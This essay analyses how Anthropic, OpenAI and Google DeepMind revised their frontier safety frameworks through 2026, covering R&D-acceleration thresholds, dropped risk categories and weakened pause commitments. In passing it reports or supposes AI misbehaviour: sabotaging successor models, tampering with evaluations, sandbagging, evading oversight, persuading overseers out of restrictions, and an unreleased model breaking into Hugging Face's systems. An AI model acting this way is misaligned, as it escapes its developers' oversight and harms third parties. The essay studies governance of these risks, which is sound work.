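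But some of the dangers depend on how much research AI does, whatever the pace. If AI writes most of the code and runs most of the experiments, a model with bad goals has many chances to sabotage its successors or tamper with the tests used to judge it. Anthropic's policy covers some of this risk with a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The offsetting forces also might not last. If a chip shortage had slowed progress, new data centers could end the shortage within a year or two, and the acceleration it had hidden would then appear all at once.

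Anthropic also changed the baseline, which in February was AI progress from 2018 to 2024. The baseline is now the faster of two rates, one that Anthropic must estimate and one that it has observed. The fastest rate over a period is always at least as high as the average, so this change probably raised the threshold. For example, if the fastest earlier rate was 12× a year instead of 9×, a developer would need 144× in one year to double it.

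Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic does not have to wait for the doubling to happen if it expects one, and it needs only a plausible case, not proof, that automation is the cause.

### Just under two

Anthropic first applied the new wording a week after it took effect. Its August 2026 Risk Report described its models as of July 15. According to Benzinga (2026), the public version reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this conclusion than before, because models had begun to score too close to the top of its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

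One of the models, which the report calls "Model 2", was stronger than anything the company had released. Mowshowitz noted that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. That is a large improvement, but the model was still far from able to replace the whole research staff, so the verdict depended on the rate of progress.

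Anthropic was less certain about that rate in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

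That suggestion is hard to argue with. In Anthropic's example, 1.97 times the normal rate corresponds to an increase of about 76× in a year, compared with 81× at the threshold, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. If the error in the 1.97 estimate had a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, perhaps to one in three, but a reader of the public report would not have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

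METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the METR researchers involved leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Crossing it would be compatible with low risk, since the threshold is supposed to give a warning before the risk becomes high.

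### What METR found in October

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research inside Anthropic, under terms that let the company redact non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

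The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other analytical choices, such as its assumptions about task difficulty, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

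METR had access to scores for unreleased models, which helped distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. A single big improvement can look like faster progress for a while. If one new model delivers half a year's progress in a day and progress then returns to its usual pace, that year will show 1.5 times the normal progress although the underlying rate has not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits that the results from public models could be explained by a one-time jump with Claude Mythos. The later internal models continued on the faster trend, which makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

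METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. That share easily satisfies a test that requires only that automation be plausibly responsible for a substantial part.

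Most of this came from AI helping people. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff saw early signs that it soon might. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but Cotra's model predicts roughly this combination of a large productivity gain and a doubled rate of progress.

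Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. This reading is reasonable because the central estimate is about two, AI seems to be the main cause, and METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's figure of 1.9 may be too high because it compares the current pace with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If some earlier sustained period was 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, the figure falls to about 1.6.

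The policy also doesn't specify whose progress counts. Its threshold refers to "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean Anthropic's models or all developers' models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic was probably at or near the threshold in October if only its own models count, but it was well short if all developers' models do. Three rewordings in 2026 had not resolved the ambiguity.

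### The prospectus

Anthropic's clearest statements about the threshold came in its share prospectus, which companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In a November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. METR published its assessment three days later. In another amendment on November 10, Anthropic stated that, based on what it expected, it had met the threshold.

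The word "expect" in the policy made this possible. If progress is 1.8 times the old rate and the company expects it to reach 2 by spring, the company has already met the threshold, without having to settle whether last month's figure was 1.9 or 2.1. This wording is sensible for a warning, because a developer that waited to prove a doubling over several generations of models would probably have its proof too late to prepare.

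It also depends heavily on the company's forecasts. In August, when its central estimate was just below two and AI was still improving, Anthropic could have expected a doubling. It might have had good reasons not to, such as suspecting that the indicator was too high. The policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look or how confident it has to be, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast changed between August and November or Anthropic only became more willing to act on it.

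The statement to investors also contrasts with what Anthropic wrote about the threshold in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released that month. Anthropic should report such a consequential finding the same way everywhere. Under the July policy, a model over the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must send any heavily redacted Risk Report covering such a model to an outside reviewer. Crossing the threshold can also require Anthropic to delay development if no competitor is close behind. On November 30, the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

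### Repair or a moving line

One reading of this history is that Anthropic was repairing a vague measure in good faith. The ambiguities were real, and it disclosed each revision. It also eventually told investors that it had met the threshold, which a company determined never to cross it would be unlikely to do.

The other explanation is that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models were approaching it. All three changes made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out that its models had reached it. It rejected the productivity reading at about the time its staff were reporting a fourfold gain, and it excluded a constant pace a week before the date of its next model assessment.

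How suspicious this pattern is depends on how often honest clarifications would make a threshold harder to cross. If half would, three in a row would all do so only one time in eight, and someone who began with a 20 percent suspicion that Anthropic was moving the threshold on purpose should raise it to about 67 percent. But Anthropic wrote its early thresholds cautiously, before it understood the danger, so most honest clarifications would make them harder to cross. If four in five would, three in a row would all do so about half the time, and the suspicion should rise only to about 33 percent.

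The April and July revisions look more like corrections. In both, Anthropic chose the meaning that better fits a threshold for runaway progress and explained why. The February revision is harder to defend, because Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold instead of clarifying it, and added no replacement that would give an earlier warning. Its models then took nine months to go from being "increasingly difficult" to rule out at the lower threshold to meeting the higher one.

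Internal records could settle much of this. If Anthropic had decided to exclude a constant pace before it saw its indicator approaching two, the July revision was probably unrelated to the result. If the drafting began after that figure circulated, the timing would look much worse. It would also help to know whether anyone proposed a simpler version of the entry-level test in February and, if so, why the company rejected it.

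Anthropic could state, without revealing trade secrets, whether Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Model 2 would have crossed the entry-level threshold, and whether the July verdict would have been different under the April wording. If the answers are the same under the old and new texts, the rewording changed very little. If Mythos Preview could already do everything an entry-level researcher does, the February rewrite removed the entry-level threshold just before a model would have crossed it.

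## Adding, dropping and moving categories of risk

A developer can change what its framework requires without rewording any threshold, by changing the list of risks it covers. A developer that raises a threshold still has to test for the ability, so readers can watch the scores approach the new threshold. But if it drops the whole category, the tests may stop too, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show whether dropping it was a mistake. When a question no longer needs constant attention, a guideline panel can take the milder step of reviewing it less often while leaving the advice in place.

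### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also had a place for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. In April 2025 OpenAI set five criteria for deciding which risks to cover. A risk that meets all of them becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds, tests and safeguards:

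- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which advanced AI would cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
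- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing these criteria, so one company's decision about what to leave out can spread to another.

Published criteria are better than a bare list, because outsiders can use them to argue that a risk belongs in the framework. But the requirement that a risk be measurable is questionable, since a risk can be serious even if nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI partly made up for this by creating "Research Categories" for risks that fail the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It promises to study these risks, develop tests for them and share summaries where feasible, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings. Research Categories have no thresholds, so a test result in one of them can't hold up a release by itself.

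| Risk in the 2023 framework | Where OpenAI put it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Model autonomy: AI that improves AI | Tracked |
| Model autonomy: long tasks without human direction | Research |
| Model autonomy: surviving and replicating | Research |
| Persuasion | Other policies |
| Unknown unknowns | Nowhere |

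OpenAI also listed two more Research Categories, for models that deliberately underperform on tests and for models that undermine their own safeguards.

OpenAI gave a good reason for moving the nuclear weapons category. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialized equipment, and OpenAI can't fully study the danger without access to classified information. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they refuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) disliked most of the revision but accepted this change.

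### Splitting up autonomy

OpenAI's case for demoting autonomy was weaker. OpenAI wrote that its threat models for long unsupervised tasks and for self-replication were not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was developing quickly and that a new benchmark already showed models coming close to replicating themselves.

Later events support Mowshowitz's view. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Sixteen months after the revision, OpenAI was dealing with an unreleased model that had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If long-range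 autonomy had been a Tracked Category, OpenAI would have had to define a dangerous level of it and test its models against that level. This might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have underestimated the model in those tests too.

OpenAI also changed a threshold when it split the category. Under the 2023 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model reached the Critical level of autonomy if it could survive and replicate profitably with minimal instructions, copy itself out of the company's systems, or conduct AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI's example of such research was finding a way to double the efficiency of computing power. Under the 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level of self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

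OpenAI's example puts the faster pace at four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three generations, or more than a year of progress at the old pace, before it could confirm that the model had met this part of the definition. OpenAI calls this part a lagging indicator and expects the superhuman scientist to provide earlier warning, but such a scientist would also be far more capable than a model that finds one large efficiency gain. Self-improvement is still on the list of tracked categories, so a reader who checked only the list would miss that the threshold had risen.

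### From four levels to two

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company later dropped the lower two levels, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if it had protected it well enough.

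The lower levels were useful to outsiders, though. Mowshowitz had used them to rate GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, on a scale where 4 is critical. With only two levels, a model far below High gets the same label as one just below it, although the second calls for much more preparation.

OpenAI also narrowed its testing. Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI makes an exception for fine-tuned models it has reason to believe are significantly more capable, but an increase that no one suspects would not trigger a test.

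### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was the only category named in 2023 that did not become at least a Research Category. OpenAI chose to handle it through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them.

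OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria but never specified which one it failed. Mowshowitz could find only one candidate, the last criterion, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that persuasion could be impossible to reverse because it had worked. People will not try to stop an AI that has convinced them it is harmless. OpenAI's old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and labeling content would do little against such a model.

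Other critics were more concerned with the timing. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that detects AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks less priority just as their models came close to posing them. But an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and called this risk vaguer than weapons or hacking and hard to test before release.

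### What the persuasion studies found in 2026

Studies published since then support both sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

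The AI's advantage came from the volume of its writing. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

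The results also extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

This is much stronger evidence of persuasive ability than OpenAI had in 2025, and it weakens the argument that nobody can measure persuasion. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

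Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to the one people fear. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

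The difference matters because a chatbot can't make people sit through a debate. Suppose one candidate leads by 51 percent to 49, so switching 1 percent of voters would produce a tie. Votes are probably harder to move than opinions on a single policy, but if the figures from Kalla's study applied to them, the trailing side would need an open conversation with about one voter in twenty. With the covert method, it would need practically every voter to use its chatbot for eight weeks.

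Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning this ability into real influence will be difficult. A successful covert campaign would be hard to spot, so the lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, though it is consistent with Kalla's result.

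### Was OpenAI right about persuasion?

Persuasion comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than it did in 2025, but still falls short. Researchers can measure it in conversation, though Kalla's results of 21 points and 1 point show that such measurements are poor predictors of covert influence. AI also makes skilled persuasion far cheaper, so the danger is probably net new. Nobody has shown how these effects could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

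The effect fades, which counts against calling the harm irremediable. But a vote is final even if the voters change their minds six months later, so an effect that lasts one week can still do irremediable harm. The studies also tested opinions on public policy and gifts to charity, not Mowshowitz's scenario of a model talking its own overseers out of restricting it.

There is some evidence about the protections OpenAI relied on instead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most increased people's belief in them, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. That is a good result for a protection outside the framework, but it covers only one kind of request. Hackenburg and colleagues used a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to argue for ordinary political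 positions, which many legitimate users also want to do.

OpenAI was probably right that persuasion did not need the same treatment as biological weapons, but wrong to stop testing for it before release. Most of the evidence that now supports treating persuasion differently came from other people, more than a year later. If Kalla had found that covert persuasion moved opinion by 15 points, the framework would not have required anyone at OpenAI to read the study. If persuasion had been a Research Category, the Safety Advisory Group would at least have received a review of the findings.

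### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a similar risk category, "harmful manipulation", to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change a lot.

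Google DeepMind and OpenAI largely agree about the danger of manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that harm from manipulation would build up slowly and that society has ways to defend itself, which is close to OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework on these grounds. Google DeepMind used them to justify avoiding very costly security, but kept the category and its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, devotes about eleven pages to whether the model had reached the manipulation threshold, roughly twice as many as to the equivalent question for CBRN weapons.

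### Google DeepMind's changes of April 2026

In April 2026, a year after OpenAI removed its lower levels, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. (Despite the similar name, OpenAI's Tracked Categories are its most serious ones.) A model reaches the new CBRN level if its help creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind then has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but does not have to write the full safety case that it requires at the higher level.

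It also merged misalignment, the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, with AI research. This mostly strengthened the rules, although such a merger can obscure a risk within a larger category. In the 2025 version, the misalignment thresholds were "intended for illustration only", and no decision depended on them. Now a model reaches the first level when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This wording puts the burden of proof on the company. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. It can still accept the model without further safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies.

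The third change raised the recommended security for three kinds of capability: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) made this the headline in September. The new level is meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminals, and may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour. Mowshowitz had earlier told Google, and then OpenAI, "You should be doing most if not all of this already." This is a fair objection to tying basic security to a threshold, because a thief can steal a model's weights before anyone has finished testing it.

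The new section on governance is three sentences long. It calls the company's internal structure "well-established and comprehensive" but names no committee or job title. Elsewhere, the framework leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function".

In 2025, Google promised a new risk assessment whenever an updated model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Since April 2026, it has promised one only if it also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. The practical difference may be small, because the 2025 version already let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate. But Google must now judge whether an improvement is dangerous before doing the full assessment that would show whether it is. The change is easy to miss because Google mentions only "more detail on our risk management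 process" in its list of changes.

Version 3.1 was still current in early December, and the October report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against both the old and new levels.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added a category for high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how its successors are trained or used. It also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons and removed all references to cyber operations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the policy does not explain the removals. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

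Anthropic could have justified removing the nuclear weapons category with the same reasons OpenAI gave, and they would have been good ones. Because it gave none, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic studied the danger and found it small, moved the work to another team, or wanted a shorter policy. They also don't know what new evidence would lead Anthropic to restore the category.

Cyber operations are a different case because Anthropic had never made them a formal category. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy listed them as a capability under "active assessment". The rewrite therefore removed a public statement that the company was looking into them and might set a threshold later, but no existing threshold or required safeguard.

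The timing was unfortunate because OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity that same month, and had rated Astra Critical by September. OpenAI's threshold gave it a reason to pause some of its work and publish its findings. Under its February policy, Anthropic would have had no cyber threshold to apply to a model with Astra's abilities, though it could still have chosen to test and restrict the model.

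Seven months after the reference was removed, evidence suggested that cyberattacks were more dangerous than expected, which made the removal harder to defend.

### When a move keeps the protection

To check whether a risk is still covered after a move, one can imagine that the developer's next model has the ability the old category was meant to catch. For the risk to be covered, someone has to run a test that would reveal the ability before release, the result has to reach a person who can delay the model, and a written rule has to require that person to act. The new rule should also be at least as hard for the developer to drop as the old one was.

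Google DeepMind's merger of risk categories is reasonable because the company still looks for models that could evade oversight, and it must now reduce the risk to an acceptable level before deploying one.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons partly passes. The company tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, and it lists stronger safeguards, worked out with the US government, as a "potential response" if the danger grows. This is weaker than a required response, but OpenAI has said what it would probably do. Its Safety Advisory Group also periodically considers whether the category needs more.

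OpenAI no longer has to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Its usage rules still forbid political campaigns from exploiting a very persuasive model, and its investigators can close the accounts of those they catch. But these protections apply to customers who misuse a model after its release. They give OpenAI no reason to delay the release, and they offer little defense if the model itself persuades people. OpenAI can also change its usage rules without the Safety Advisory Group review required for changes to the framework.

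Anthropic's removals fall short because the company doesn't say in its policy where else the removed risks are covered. If another document covers cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, one sentence pointing to it would let readers check that the protection remains.

Passing the test need not take much work, because measuring a danger is much easier than guarding against it. OpenAI could make persuasion a Research Category in the framework it is now rewriting, and repeat an experiment like Kalla's once a year with its newest model. It could state in advance that if eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by more than, say, 5 points, the Safety Advisory Group would have to decide before the next release whether to track the risk again. Kalla found a shift of 1 point, which would not require OpenAI to restrict anything.

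## Weakening safeguards and withdrawing commitments

A developer can keep its thresholds and list of risks but promise to do less about those risks. Anthropic has done this three times since early 2025. The first two changes were narrow, but the third withdrew its policy's central promise.

| Date | Old text | New text | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards | Thresholds do not come grouped in neat levels |
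| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Neither group matters much to the dangers behind ASL-3 |
| February 24, 2026 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind (2023 wording) | Modest company plans, and industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | One company's pause might not make the world safer |

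### The next level's tests and the insiders

The rule Anthropic dropped in March 2025 had supported its promise to pause, because a company can only pause at a threshold it has defined. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had relied on this rule when defending the 2023 policy against a critic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces the exchange, in which Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had committed to work out, before its models reached ASL-3, what would make it stop scaling beyond that level.

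Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards within two months of dropping the rule, so the tests for the next level would have been due almost immediately. It had done some of the work. The revision that dropped the rule also added a threshold for state weapons programs and more detail on the safeguards for automated research. But in 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined".

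After the May change, ASL-3 security has to protect against fewer potential thieves. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month, at most 17 days after relaxing it.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addressed. The weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on almost any request) than through theft. The danger from automated research came from models sabotaging the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

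The second reason is sound, but the first is based only on how likely each route is, not on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a jailbreak gives 1,000 would-be attackers an unguarded model for ten days, until Anthropic patches it. If an employee posts the weights online instead, the same people can use the model for a year or more, and Anthropic can't recall the weights. The leak gives them about 36 times as many days of access, so it would have to be less than a thirty-sixth as likely to be the smaller problem. It may well be that unlikely, since few employees could steal the weights and a government that obtained them would probably keep them to itself, but Anthropic gave no estimate.

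These arguments were just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic last revised the standard. By May 2025, Anthropic would soon have to meet it. Mowshowitz counts it among the policy's failures that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and this change fits that description. Anthropic could have reduced the suspicion that it changed the standard for convenience by reporting whether its security already met the old version.

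Anthropic's policy has since been revised to cover insiders again. For AI that automates research, Anthropic plans to log its critical development work and search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders. It goes further in its recommendations for the industry, asking developers to restrict what employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with their models.

### The redesign of February 2026

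Anthropic explicitly promised a pause in its 2023 policy and implied one in later versions. Williams and Freund point out that it removed the implied promise in the February 2026 version, leaving it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its remaining plans. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases its policy doesn't cover. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

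The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
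| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Finish ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, and test safeguards and alignment | Make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and malicious employees won't be able to cause a catastrophe |

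The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans grows with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, it lists projects it will complete but warns that it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. The recommended security for automated research is roughly Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, which would protect model weights against states. RAND considers the next level up "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

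Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not keep up, but now starts from a lower standard and adopts a higher one if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They stress that the change did not remove any protection already in place.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are supposed to partly make up for the loss. In each one, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it has crossed any thresholds and met its own recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund know of no other leading AI company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

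A report is a weaker restraint than a promise to pause, though. Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high and still release the model, and Williams and Freund doubt that this would alarm the public as much as a pause would. Anthropic can also depart from the safeguards described in a report, as long as it tracks the noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in a later report.

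### The roadmap and its rule against lowering goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is for the company to be better at finding jailbreaks on its own than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the goals as public targets against which the company will grade itself, rather than "hard commitments".

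Anthropic may change the goals in its roadmap, but it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It also promises to keep past roadmaps on the same web page as the current one, and its Risk Reports must cover changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed.

Suppose the deadline for the jailbreak goal arrives and Anthropic's team has found 60 jailbreaks, while outsiders have found 100. Under the rule, Anthropic should not lower the goal to finding half as many as the outsiders. It could reasonably change the goal if it learned that the count was a poor measure because most of the outsiders' 100 were variations on one trick. The word "simply" makes the rule loose, because a company that has missed its goal can usually find some other fault with the goal. But anyone can look up the original goal in the old roadmap and ask whether Anthropic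 found the fault before or after it fell behind.

Anthropic has no such rule for the policy itself. If it had applied one in May 2025, it would have had to consider whether it was excluding insiders because they posed little danger or because it could not stop them.

Outsiders still depend on Anthropic to set the goals and judge its own progress. Williams and Freund suggested it could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending on those goals.

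### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one of them pauses development to build safeguards and the others carry on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

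RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), uses rough numbers to illustrate the argument against a careful company dropping out. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when a careful company builds it first, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, the careful company lowers the chance of a good outcome by dropping out.

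Unlike a company that drops out, one that pauses temporarily uses the time to make its own AI safer and might keep its lead. Suppose the chance of success is 80 percent without a pause, 90 percent if the company pauses and keeps its lead, and 60 percent if it pauses and loses it. Pausing is then worthwhile as long as the risk of losing the lead is below one in three, since at that level the overall chance is again 80 percent (two thirds of 90 plus one third of 60). The case against pausing is therefore strong when rivals are weeks behind and the pause achieves little, but weak when they are further behind or the safeguards are nearly ready.

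Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning but think that if regulation is the only solution, the company should campaign for it harder than it was. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like Risk Reports.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic went further than the argument required. Its earlier policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold first without equivalent protections. Now it is willing to cross one first, when rivals' models may not already pose enough risk to make the risk it adds small. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic's example to make others less willing to accept sacrifices for safety.

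Another objection is that Anthropic treats political will as something outside its control. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that AI companies help to create that will, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years telling the public that a pause was not worth considering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants laws to slow it down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these laws would block the training of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic used to impose a similar rule on itself, and the laws would extend it to all developers.

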